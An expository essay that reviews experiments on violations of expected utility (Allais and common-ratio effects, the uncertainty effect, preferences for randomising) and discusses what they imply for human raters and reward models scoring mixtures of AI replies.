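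In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) ran seven new studies with 2,391 people and found that the effects shrink but usually persist when gambles are played repeatedly. One question offered $60 for certain or an 80% chance of $100, and a paired question offered a 25% chance of $60 or a 20% chance of $100. In the six studies where each person answered both questions, 56% of people choosing for a single play took the sure $60 in the first and the 20% chance of $100 in the second, compared with 48% of people choosing for 10 or 100 plays. For a second pair of questions, with chances as low as 1% and 2%, the figure fell from 61% for a single play to 47% for multiple plays.

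This is surprising, because repetition removes nearly all the risk from the first question. Over 100 plays, the safe option pays $6,000 and the gamble pays $8,000 on average, with about a one-in-a-million chance of paying less than $6,000. DeKay and colleagues tried asking people which option pays more on average, having them estimate the totals, and telling them the likely range of winnings. These prompts led more people to choose the option with the higher average payout, but did not generally eliminate the effects over many plays. People with better numerical skills showed the effects too.

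Earlier studies found that repeated play completely eliminated this inconsistency with expected utility. DeKay and colleagues combined those results with their new ones. For a single play, the odds of choosing the gamble were about 7 times as high in the low-probability version of questions like the $60/$100 one as in the original version. For many plays, they were about 3 times as high. Repetition thus makes people more consistent with expected utility, but still far from fully consistent.

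If a million users of a deployed model each receive one reply from the 95-to-5 mixture, and failures are independent, the number of harmful replies will almost certainly lie between 49,000 and 51,000. The developer therefore faces an almost fixed division of good and bad outcomes, even though each user faces a gamble. A rater who adds up the benefits and harms to users will give the harmful replies a weight of 5%, as a reward model does, even if the same rater would give the 5% too much weight when imagining one user at risk.

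Adding up outcomes is harder to justify for harm than for money. A gambler who loses one bet can make up for it with the next, but a patient who receives a dangerous dose gets nothing from the excellent advice that others received. DeKay and colleagues note that the usual effects of repeated play extend beyond money, at least when people consider it reasonable to combine the outcomes. A rater who thinks about fairness between users may refuse to combine them, and telling that rater about a million conversations would then make the 50,000 harmed users more vivid without making the gamble more acceptable.

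How often people make decisions may also affect how much risk they accept. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) examines investors' tendency to avoid risk when they evaluate their results often. Two studies separately varied how often people received feedback and how often they could change their investments, and only the frequency of decisions explained the tendency. A rater who makes one choice for a whole deployment might therefore accept more risk than one who decides again for each conversation, even if both see every failure. DeKay and colleagues also distinguish a single choice that covers many plays from a series of separate choices. Choosing a model to deploy resembles the single choice, while normal preference labelling resembles the series.

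### What each display would probably do to raters

Raters who see the odds on screen are likely to be too cautious about rare harm. The curves that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 suggest roughly how much. With the earlier utilities of 1 for the good reply and 2 for the excellent one, and an error message at a neutral 0, a rater who obeys expected utility refuses the 95-to-5 mixture only if the harmful reply is worse than −18. A rater who follows the curves refuses it if the harmful reply is worse than about −5.

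If 90% of conversations end in an error message under either system and raters are shown the multiplied-out odds, they choose between a 10% chance of the good reply and a mixture with a 9.5% chance of the excellent reply and a 0.5% chance of the harmful one. The limit moves to about −7. Raters who value the harmful reply between −5 and −7 would switch from the steady reply to the mixture, the usual common ratio effect. Those who value it lower would keep refusing the mixture. Between −7 and −18, their choices would be consistent with independence, but they would still judge the risk very differently from an optimiser. The −7 limit is quite uncertain because the 0.5% chance is outside the range where the curve fits well.

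A two-stage description of the same overloaded service should largely remove the switch. If the screen shows that 90% of conversations fail whichever system runs, and then gives each system's odds for the rest, raters will probably ignore the failures and choose as they would without them. When a company sends a tenth of its traffic to a new model, they should likewise ignore the nine tenths that the launch doesn't affect. Their answer would then not depend on the share of traffic, as independence requires. But it could differ from their answer to the multiplied-out list, which would violate reduction. Raters who score the two-stage system alone are more likely to mark it down for being complicated.

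Small random batches should produce the opposite error to stated odds. Most raters would see no harmful reply and choose the mixture, which would look like a tolerance for risk that they may not have. With a fixed batch of 19 excellent replies and one harmful one, any error should be smaller, and its direction is hard to predict. The harmful reply would probably get less weight than a stated 5% chance, but it is the most memorable item on the screen, and a rater who reads it last may give it extra weight. Varying its position would show how much the judgement depends on order.

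## Goods, health, feelings and ratings: evidence beyond choices over money

In most of these experiments, people choose between options involving sums of money. People who rate AI responses evaluate text, and in many interfaces they give scores instead of making choices. Experiments with other outcomes and other ways of answering give some idea of how much each difference matters.

### Scores instead of choices

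Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, gave 158 students Kahneman and Tversky's 3,000/4,000 pair in imaginary dollars. Each student chose an option in each question, stated the lowest price they would accept for each of the four lotteries, and rated each lottery by itself on a scale from a very sad face to a very happy one. About half the students rated on a slider with 2,000 positions and the rest on a five-point scale.

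| Way of answering | People | Safer both times | Gamble both times | Safer, then gamble | Gamble, then safer | At least one tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, no ties allowed | 79 | 35% | 9% | 53% | 3% | – |
| Rating on the slider | 74 | 77% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| Selling price | 158 | 12% | 28% | 14% | 9% | 37% |

The usual common ratio effect was the most frequent pattern in the choices but was rare in the ratings, where most students favoured the safer option both times. No student showed the effect in all three tasks (choosing, rating and pricing). Probability weighting predicts the same pattern however people answer, so it can't explain these results on its own. Schneider and Shor suggest that people rate by feeling and set prices by calculation. Students took about 9 seconds over a rating and 21 over a price, which fits that idea.

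On the slider, 86% of students gave rankings that expected utility allows, compared with 44% of those who had to choose. But the median rating of the sure $3,000 was 2,000, the top of the scale, so many students could not have rated the gamble above it. The higher percentage therefore does not show that people who give scores obey expected utility.

The rankings also leave out the size of the ratings. If ratings measure utility, dividing the chances of winning by four should reduce the gap between the two options to a quarter. The average gap fell from 157 points to 56 rather than the expected 39, but that difference could be chance. However, the 25% chance of $3,000 had an average rating of 1,507, while expected utility would put it at about 1,240 if students had rated winning nothing at the neutral midpoint of 1,000. Either they gave a 25% chance too much weight, or they would have rated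 even winning nothing as fairly pleasant. We can't tell which, because nobody rated that outcome.

A study of AI responses could avoid this gap by having raters score every component as well as the mixture. Suppose a rater gives the excellent reply 9 out of 10 and the harmful one 0. The 95-to-5 mixture should then score 8.55. If the rater gives it 5, they haven't necessarily violated independence, because scores may be a distorted measure of utility. But a developer still couldn't predict the rater's score for the mixture by averaging the component scores, as the optimiser does.

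The rating scale can also determine the result. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, the good reply can score at most 9 if the excellent one scores higher, and the harmful reply can't score below 0. The average score of the 95-to-5 mixture is therefore at least half a point higher than the good reply's score. A rater who thinks the harmful reply is bad enough to make the mixture worse than the good reply can't express this. The earlier utilities of 2, 1 and −30 would correspond to scores of 10, about 9.7 and 0.

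A scale with an upper limit may also make people more willing to take risks. In *When Payoffs Look Like Probabilities* (Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie), 145 students chose between a 25% chance of $2,170 and a 20% chance of $2,976, both from a pot of $3,100. When the prizes appeared in dollars, 51% chose the safer gamble. When the same prizes appeared as 70% and 96% of the pot, only 25% did. Müller-Trede and colleagues attribute this to people being more sensitive to differences near either end of a bounded scale. If an experimenter labelled two replies "7 out of 10" and "9.6 out of 10", raters might therefore accept more risk to get the better one than if they read the replies without scores.

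### Feelings, health and forecasts

Some replies provoke stronger feelings than others, and strong feelings may make people less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked 40 students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 30% when both prizes were certain and by 65% when each had a 1% chance. This is a common ratio test in which one prize is not money, and under expected utility the two shares should be equal.

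In another experiment, closer to the problem of rare harm, they asked how much people would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock or a chance of losing $20.

| Median payment to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the payment rose 18-fold for the money but by less than half for the shock. If raters react to a dangerous medical reply as people reacted to the shock, they may object to a 1% failure rate almost as strongly as to a much higher one. They would then resemble the rater described earlier, who had zero tolerance for one kind of harm.

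However, the kiss result did not replicate. Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, repeated the question with about 7,000 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. The project didn't repeat the shock experiment, but the failed replication makes the general theory less convincing. It is still worth testing whether raters are insensitive to the probability of an upsetting reply, and the test would need to use several probabilities.

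The evidence on health points more clearly towards the Allais effect. Adam Oliver (2003), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Test of the Allais Paradox Using Health Outcomes*, replaced the prizes in an Allais problem with health outcomes and found that people still violated independence systematically. So the effect does not depend on how people value money. But people in health experiments usually imagine their own treatment, while a rater judges advice to a stranger.

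People can also prefer an erratic source of answers without violating expected utility. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, 2020) found, in nine studies with 4,820 people, that each extra unit of error in a forecast bothers people less than the one before. Other things being equal, people preferred methods with more variable performance, and they chose between methods by how likely each seemed to give a nearly perfect answer.

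Suppose the harm from an error is the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 does a harm of 2. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 otherwise does an average harm of 1.5, despite a larger average error. Someone who prefers the human is maximising expected utility with a curved utility function. A reward model can represent this preference if it learns the harm of each error from raters, but a developer who averages the errors will wrongly favour the algorithm. For factual questions, raters may sometimes prefer a mixture of responses to a consistent one, the opposite of what the certainty effect suggests.

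### Mixtures valued below their worst component

Under expected utility, and generally under prospect theory, the value of a mixture lies between the values of its best and worst components. Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu (2006) found a violation in *The Uncertainty Effect*. One group of people would pay an average of $26.10 for a $50 bookstore gift card, while another group would pay an average of only $16.12 for an even chance of a $50 or a $100 card. The lottery's worst outcome is the $50 card, so aversion to a bad outcome can't explain the lower price.

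People may have misunderstood the lottery. In *How certain is the uncertainty effect?*, Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009) put two gift cards into a bag in front of participants and asked how much they would pay to draw one. Participants valued the lottery above its worse card in all three tasks that the researchers repeated, including one with real money. Rydval and colleagues also describe a study by Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen in which only 29–43% of people understood the original kind of wording. Using a coin flip or a spinner raised that to 69–87%, and the effect seemed to occur only among people who failed the comprehension test.

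Misunderstanding may not explain every case. Rydval and colleagues also report that Doron Sonsino had people value three gift cards and then lotteries between them, with their earlier valuations on the screen, and 27% of them valued at least one lottery below both of its cards. But Sonsino ran the experiment online with a complicated auction, so confusion could also have contributed to this result.

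Small changes in wording can remove most of the effect. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, gave people a hypothetical choice between $25 in cash and a $50 Amazon card, and 37% took the cash. When a lottery between a $50 and a $100 card replaced the $50 card, 62% took the cash. Adding one sentence to tell people that the lottery guaranteed at least a $50 card reduced this to 45%, and the remaining difference from 37% could easily be chance. In a second survey, 24% took the cash over the card and 40% took it over the lottery. When the lottery's description gave the number of players out of every 100 who would win each card, the 40% fell to 21%. The effect also disappeared when people chose between real bonuses of less than a dollar in cash and up to a dollar in gift cards.

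Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016), in *When Risk is Weird*, give another explanation. To create a risk, an experimenter has to add something odd to an ordinary purchase, such as a coin flip that decides which gift card the buyer gets. Nobody explains why a seller would do this, and buyers may be suspicious. To separate the oddity from the risk, Mislavsky and Simonsohn also sold cards of known value in the same odd ways. In one study with imaginary purchases, people would pay these average amounts:

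| How the buyer gets the card | $50 card for certain | Even chance of a $50 or $100 card |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it outright | $43.50 | – |
| Buys a token and exchanges it | $31.64 | $37.23 |
| Pays to open a locked box | $29.44 | $25.23 |

People will pay less for either lottery than for a $50 card bought outright, which reproduces the original effect. But they will also pay $12 to $14 less for a certain $50 card when buying it involves the token or the box. With either of these odd purchase methods, the amounts people will pay for the lottery and for the certain card don't differ reliably. Mislavsky and Simonsohn conclude that unexplained features of the purchase account for most or all of the effect, and add that risk may make the purchase seem even odder.

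A question about a mixture of AI responses can easily contain the same flaw. If one system "always gives this reply" and the other "picks one of these replies at random", raters may wonder why anybody would build the second system. To avoid this, the experimenter could describe both systems as drawing one of 20 possible replies, with all 20 being good in the first system. As a check, the experimenter could also ask about a mixture of good and excellent replies. Raters who score that mixture below the good reply have probably misunderstood the question or distrust the setup, so their answers about harmful mixtures would be hard to interpret.

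This problem may be less serious when the probabilities are uneven. Gneezy, List and Wu found the effect when the odds were 50/50 or 60/40 but not when they were more unequal, and a 95-to-5 mixture is much more unequal than 60/40. But Sonsino found more violations when the better outcome was less likely, so it is safest to include the check at whatever odds the study uses.

### Mixtures preferred to every component

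People may also value a mixture above its best component, which expected utility rules out. McGranaghan and colleagues' valuations showed this liking for mixtures. Other experimenters have looked for it by letting people randomise for themselves.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery paid 38 tokens with probability 75% and 77 tokens otherwise, and the second paid 16 or 94 tokens with equal chances. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. The students saw each question several times, spread through the session, and 90% gave different answers to the same question at least once. We would expect this if people make mistakes or change their minds.

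Later in the session, Agranov and Ortoleva asked questions three times in a row and told the students in advance that they would. The computer paid for one randomly selected round, so a student who chose the first lottery twice and the second once had in effect picked a two-to-one mixture. Seventy-one percent of students switched in this way at least once. They took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer to a difficult question and 2 seconds over each repeat, as though carrying out a plan. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 switchers, 41 of whom said they had switched deliberately. Most of those who gave deliberate reasons mentioned hedging, variety or the different risks of the options.

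Someone who obeys expected utility could switch between options if exactly indifferent, but would never pay to have a coin decide. In some questions, Agranov and Ortoleva offered students a coin flip between two lotteries for one token (five cents), and 29% paid for it at least once. The students randomised almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. Presumably, few raters would want to send any traffic to a reply that is worse in every respect.

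Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, gave 144 students a more direct way to mix. The students moved a slider between two lotteries with prizes of $2, $10 and $30, and a pie chart showed the overall odds at each position. One end might offer a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $30, and the other a 65% chance of $2 and a 35% chance of $30. Halfway between them, the chances were 32.5% for $2, 45% for $10 and 22.5% for $30. The students saw only these overall odds, so difficulty with compound lotteries can't explain their answers.

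Across 79 sliders, the students chose a mixture 45% of the time, and 136 of them did so at least once. Only one student's choices fitted expected utility exactly, but the test allowed no mistakes, and only 14 students' choices fitted any stable set of preferences. Better evidence against expected utility is that 131 students chose mixtures at more than one rate of exchange between the chances of $2 and $30. Under expected utility, a person would choose a mixture only if indifferent along the whole slider, which can happen at only one such rate.

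Mistakes could still account for some of this. Feldman and Rehbeck show that nearly all the students' choices were more consistent than random slider movements, but this doesn't rule out people who obey expected utility and stop the slider a little short of the end. They found much the same when they ignored the 5% of the slider nearest each end. They also acknowledge that expected utility with a separate error on each lottery can produce the same choices as a preference for mixing. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney uses an experiment designed to separate the explanations and attributes most mixing to stochastic choice, and only a small share to a real taste for mixtures or an inability to compare the options.

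Some people also randomise when it can only lower their chances. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found a sizable group who randomised across very different kinds of question, including some where one option was more likely to win. In their survey *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that this kind of randomising fell when people answered one round at a time and learned after each whether it would count. Randomising between options that each had some advantage did not fall significantly. The behaviour therefore looks like partly a misunderstanding and partly a preference.

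The description of the random option also matters. Agranov and Ortoleva's survey covers one experiment in which 53% of people used a free coin flip. In another, people could receive one of the options at random by choosing "I am not sure what to choose", and they did so less than 10% of the time. Agranov and Ortoleva also mention early results in which people who liked randomising between gains disliked randomising between losses. If this holds for text, raters might want a model to alternate between two good replies but object to a mixture of two replies that could each cause harm.

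A developer could use the slider method almost unchanged, showing raters two replies and asking them to set how often the model should give each. A single choice between the replies can't show that a rater wants the model to give each some of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model would treat an even split among raters as evidence that the replies' scores are equal.

### When the coin toss is fair

Sometimes a preference for randomising seems reasonable. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised such a case against John Harsanyi's argument that social choices should obey expected utility. Suppose two people have equal claims to something only one of them can have. Giving it to either is equally good, but tossing a coin seems better than choosing one of them outright, because the toss gives both a chance.

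Mark Machina told a similar story in 1989 about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright. She refuses because he has already had his chance. For the mother, Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is different from Abigail getting it without one.

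Experiments suggest that other people's interests make randomising more attractive. Agranov and Ortoleva's survey describes a study by Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher in which people could keep €7.50 for themselves, give €5 each to themselves and another person, or toss a coin between the two. About a third tossed the coin, compared with 6% when the choice was between money and a mug for themselves. But they may have done so because they were torn between selfishness and generosity, not because they wanted to treat equal claims fairly, as in Diamond's case.

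Defenders of expected utility usually reply that Diamond and Machina have described the outcomes too coarsely. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" should count as one outcome and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" as another. If the first has a utility of 1 and the second 0.8, and the same goes for Benjamin, then the toss has an expected utility of 1 and picking either child has a utility of 0.8. The mother prefers the toss without violating independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two sure options.

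This saves the mother from the charge of irrationality, but the same move can save anyone. Suppose she gives Abigail the treat with probability q, and let V(q) be any function at all that describes how much she likes each value of q. Now include q in the description of the outcome, and give "Abigail gets the treat after a draw with probability q" and the matching outcome for Benjamin a utility of V(q). The expected utility is

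q × V(q) + (1 − q) × V(q) = V(q)

Every pattern of preferences now fits expected utility, even that of a mother who loves draws at 37% and hates them at 38%, so the independence axiom no longer rules anything out. Allais's answers become consistent in the same way if getting nothing after turning down a sure 100 million counts as a different outcome from simply getting nothing.

The finer outcomes also cause a technical problem, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including one that gives a single outcome for certain. Nobody can receive "the treat after a fair toss" for certain without a toss, so some of the comparisons the theorem requires involve impossible situations.

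In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in fairness seems to count under this rule, but the difference between draws at 37% and 38% doesn't seem to. The rule makes the axiom meaningful again, but someone has to judge which preferences are rational before applying the axiom, and some cases are hard. For example, a harmful reply may seem worse if the system that gave it replaced a perfectly safe one than if nothing safer existed, because the operator was negligent in the first case. If that difference counts, many raters who favour certainty no longer violate the axiom.

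Reward learning adds a stricter practical limit. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the text is the same whether it came from a fair draw or a biased system. A score that depended on how the response was drawn would have to depend on the policy π, and the optimiser would have to maximise

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y, π)

This quantity may not be linear in the probabilities, because changing the policy also changes the scores. So even if redescribing the outcome shows that a rater is rational, it may still be wrong to average fixed scores for single responses.

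### Jokes and political framing

A rater who wants a model to vary its jokes probably wants this because a joke is less funny the second time. Suppose a user asks for a joke on two occasions. On first hearing, joke A is worth 10 and joke B is worth 9, and either is worth 2 when repeated.

| What the model does | Average total for the user |
|---|---|
| Always tells A | 12 |
| Picks A or B at random each time | 15.25 |
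| Tells A first and B second | 19 |

A reward model fitted only to the first-time values scores A higher, and training then favours the worst of these three policies. Redescribing the outcome as the whole series of jokes the user hears works well here, because the difference between a new joke and an old one easily passes Broome's test. If the model has access to the earlier conversation, the developer can include it in the prompt, and an ordinary reward model can learn that repeats score lower. The best policy then needs no randomness. Random variation is necessary only when the model has no access to the earlier jokes, and scoring each joke by itself would still not encourage it.

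Political framing is harder. Suppose people ask a model to explain a proposed tax, and the explanation can begin with the case for it or the case against it. Each user sees one explanation, and the two are equally accurate and useful. A rater might want the model to use each opening half the time so that it doesn't push millions of people in one direction. This rater cares about the balance across conversations, which can't be found in any single conversation.

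We can treat the outcome as the share of all users who see each opening. With a million users, these shares are almost fixed, so there is almost no risk. The rater prefers an even split to an uneven one, which expected utility can represent but scores for single explanations can't. If the two openings score equally, a model that led with the case for the tax 80% of the time before training with a KL penalty would still do so afterward.

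A developer could correct this by giving the rarer opening a bonus. By the earlier formula for the best policy, a bonus of β × ln 4, or about 1.39β, turns an 80/20 split into an even one. But raters don't think the rarer opening is better, and the size of the bonus depends on the starting model and the strength of the penalty. Setting a target for the split itself would be more faithful to the rater.

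An experimenter could also test whether raters want an even split or a fair draw by offering a system that alternates, so that every second user sees the case for the tax first. Raters who are equally happy with this care about the shares, while those who insist on a random draw care about the procedure, like Machina's mother. Raters should also be offered a single explanation that gives both cases equal prominence. Those who prefer it to any mixture of the one-sided openings want balance within each reply, and an ordinary reward model can learn that preference.

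## Do people stand by their violations when these are explained to them?

Raters who want an even split of political framings can give a reason for it. People who give Allais's answers may also have a reason, or they may have made a mistake they would correct once they noticed it. A developer would want to remove mistakes from the training data but respect preferences, and choices alone don't show whether a violation is a mistake or a preference. Several experimenters have therefore explained the violation to people and let them choose again.

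### Savage's change of mind

The best-known person to correct his own violation is Leonard Savage, who helped found modern expected utility theory. Mongin recounts that Allais put one or more choice problems to Savage on the sidelines of a conference in Paris in 1952, and that Savage's answers violated the theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage admitted that he had chosen the sure prize in Allais's first question and the riskier gamble in the second, and that he still felt drawn to both answers.

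Savage then restated the problem as the draw from 100 tickets shown earlier and ignored the 89 shared tickets. Both questions became a choice between the middle prize for certain and 10 chances in 11 of a prize five times as large. Savage preferred the certain prize, so he kept his first answer, reversed the second and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend this as genuine reasoning, in reply to the philosopher John Broome, who criticises arguments that assume people can reason their way to rationality.

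The table doesn't show which of the two conflicting answers to change. Someone who preferred the 10-in-11 gamble would have kept the second answer and reversed the first. The argument also works only for people who agree that the 89 shared tickets are irrelevant, and Allais did not agree.

### The case for keeping both answers

Allais thought that rationality under risk required only a consistent ranking of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and respect for dominance, which means never choosing an option when another offers better chances at every prize level. Independence does not follow from these requirements. Besides the appeal of certainty, Mongin finds a second argument against independence in Allais's writings, that the chances within a lottery can complement each other. The same 11 tickets complete a guarantee of 100 million francs in option A but give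 only a small chance of winning anything in option C. Defenders of independence reply that only one ticket is drawn, so the prizes on different tickets never combine as bread and butter do. But a guarantee is a feature of the whole option, and a person can value it before the draw.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a more precise defence in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's formula is

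value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 95% chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts as about 90%. With the earlier utilities of 1 for the good reply and 2 for the excellent one, this person refuses the 95-to-5 mixture if the harmful reply is worse than about −8, whereas the limit under expected utility is −18. Extended to three outcomes, the same r gives Allais's answers for someone to whom 500 million is worth twice as much as 100 million.

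Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting has almost the same mathematical form as Buchak's risk weighting, but Buchak interprets it differently. Buchak's cautious person judges a 5% chance correctly but cares more about how badly things could go. A rater who misjudges small chances and a rater who has thought carefully about risk could therefore make identical choices.

Critics object that such people can't stick to their plans. Suppose someone chooses Allais's option D over C and then learns that one of the 11 relevant tickets has been drawn. They would now swap for the certain 100 million if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that anyone who departs from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or consider something other than consequences. Defenders of rival theories dispute the argument or accept its conclusion. As explained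 earlier, such conflicts need not affect a model that gives a single reply.

### Showing people the opposing argument

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people accept these arguments. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed each person an argument against the answers they had given, and asked the questions again. Violating independence remained the most common pattern. But the prizes were imaginary and the group was small.

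Researchers at the University of Osnabrück published a larger version in 2023, with 147 people and real money. Participants first made 30 choices, including a pair like Allais's in which 75 of the 100 tickets paid the same under both options. They then saw their two answers to that pair, with an argument for answering differently. They read that the argument came from "some economists" and that they didn't have to follow it. Finally, they made both choices again.

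| First pair of answers | People | Argument shown | Switched as the argument recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed independence | 87 | Allais's | 31 (36%) |
| Violated independence | 60 | Savage's | 32 (53%) |

The share of people who obeyed independence was 59% both before and after, because switches toward and away from obeying it cancelled out. Among the violations, Allais's pattern and the reverse pattern were about equally common at first, but afterwards 50 people gave Allais's answers and 11 gave the reverse. The researchers conclude that violating independence can be reasonable, and that explaining the axiom persuades some people but doesn't raise overall compliance if others hear the case against it.

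They also conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, since 31 people switched from obeying independence to Allais's answers and only 16 switched the other way. But these counts come from groups of different sizes. All 87 people who obeyed independence saw Allais's argument, while the published figures imply that only 33 to 42 people began with Allais's answers. Savage's argument therefore persuaded 38–48% of that smaller group, at least as high a rate as the 36% for Allais's. Savage's argument probably worked even better on people with the reverse pattern, which has no well-known defence.

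The experiment had no group that answered again without reading an argument, so some of the switching could be noise. A person who answered carelessly the second time would have an even chance of obeying independence, which makes the 53% hard to interpret. The effect of Allais's argument is clearer, because careless answers would have led about as many people to the reverse pattern as to Allais's, and only 2 of the 87 people who had obeyed independence moved to the reverse pattern.

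### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

People may feel pressure to agree with an expert's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce this pressure by confronting people with rules they had chosen themselves. They showed 110 people, mostly students, a series of rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves. Under the independence rule, for example, a participant would pick one of two lotteries and the rule would then select the matching mixture. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to test whether people would accept anything that looked like a rule.

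Of the participants, 83% accepted independence and 14% accepted its opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations, and 75% of those who had accepted independence broke it at least once. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it.

Finally, participants saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change neither. The table shows what they did for three of the six rules and for the opposite of independence. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the independence axiom.

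| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

These are shares of violations, so people who broke a rule several times count more than once. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of such rules are often mistakes. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and independence, they were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule. But nearly half of these conflicts were left unresolved, far more than for the two simpler rules.

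Leaving a conflict unresolved doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the rule. Participants also left 49% of their dominance violations unresolved, although 90% had accepted that rule and even Allais considered it a requirement of rationality. The dominance questions, like the independence questions, involved mixtures, so people may have had trouble seeing what was wrong with their choices. They may also have been tired or unwilling to make the effort.

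### Did people revise because they were persuaded?

Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up with 500 people online makes the result for independence look weaker. Those who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of violations. The rate was also 31% among those who had accepted its opposite, a rule with no merit, and then violated that. This suggests that many revisions came from confusion or a wish to be consistent, and had little to do with the merits of independence.

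Other details from the follow-up fit this explanation. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Among people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a quick response can mean a strong preference, but it could equally mean people deferred to the rule without much thought.

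Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the original data one rule at a time. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which people revised their choices to fit the real rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, where people corrected 21% of violations of the real rule and 7% of violations of its opposite. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject independence, but also that rules about mixtures may be too complex for people to recognise their own violations. Clearer teaching could help a developer only if the second explanation is right.

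Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design in ways that could favour the opposite conclusion. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the real ones look better by comparison, and called each rule a "choice assistant". They let everyone revise, including people who had not accepted the rule. Most participants also saw the lotteries in a format that showed what they would have won with the other option, which made regret easier to anticipate.

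One of their rules, branch independence, requires that a preference stay the same when an outcome shared by both options changes. This is the part of independence that Allais's questions test. Only 40% of 237 participants accepted it at first. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. By these definitions, 58 people violated branch independence intentionally and 6 by mistake.

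But under this definition, someone who rejected the rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing is an intentional violator, even if they were merely tired or wanted to make their own choices. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had accepted the rule at first, the intentional share of these violations fell from 91% to 62.5%. The answer therefore depends heavily on whom the experimenter includes and what counts as acceptance. None of these experiments shows whether most violations of independence are mistakes or considered preferences.

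### What a training step for raters could justify

A developer could adapt these designs for raters. Raters would choose between mixtures of responses, see where their answers conflict, read the arguments for and against independence, and choose again. They should be free to keep both conflicting answers, and a comparison group should answer again without reading any arguments.

There is a good case for letting raters reconsider when they have misread the question. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, surveyed people about hypothetical investments and let them reconsider choices that conflicted with expected utility. According to Herweg and colleagues, people who saw simple and compound versions of a choice together tended to revise their choices towards independence. Raters could likewise see the stated odds and the two-stage description of the same system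 side by side. Reconsideration would also help with cyclic preferences between single replies, which a reward model can't represent and people seem willing to correct.

Explaining violations to raters wouldn't justify treating every remaining violation as an error. The result could also depend on which argument raters read. If everyone in the Osnabrück experiment had read only Savage's argument, and the people who already obeyed independence had kept their answers, compliance would have risen from 59% to 81% at the observed switching rate. If everyone had read only Allais's argument, and the people who already violated independence had kept their answers, compliance would have fallen to 37%. A developer who taught raters only the case for independence could therefore produce data that fit the reward model better without learning anything about what raters value.

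Even a sincere revision can go in two directions. Suppose a rater prefers the steady reply to the 95-to-5 mixture but prefers the mixture when half of all users get an error message. The rater could obey independence by choosing the steady reply both times, which implies a utility below −18 for the harmful reply, or by choosing the mixture both times, which implies a utility above −18. The developer should record which answer the rater changed and why, and ask again later with new replies to see whether the change lasts.

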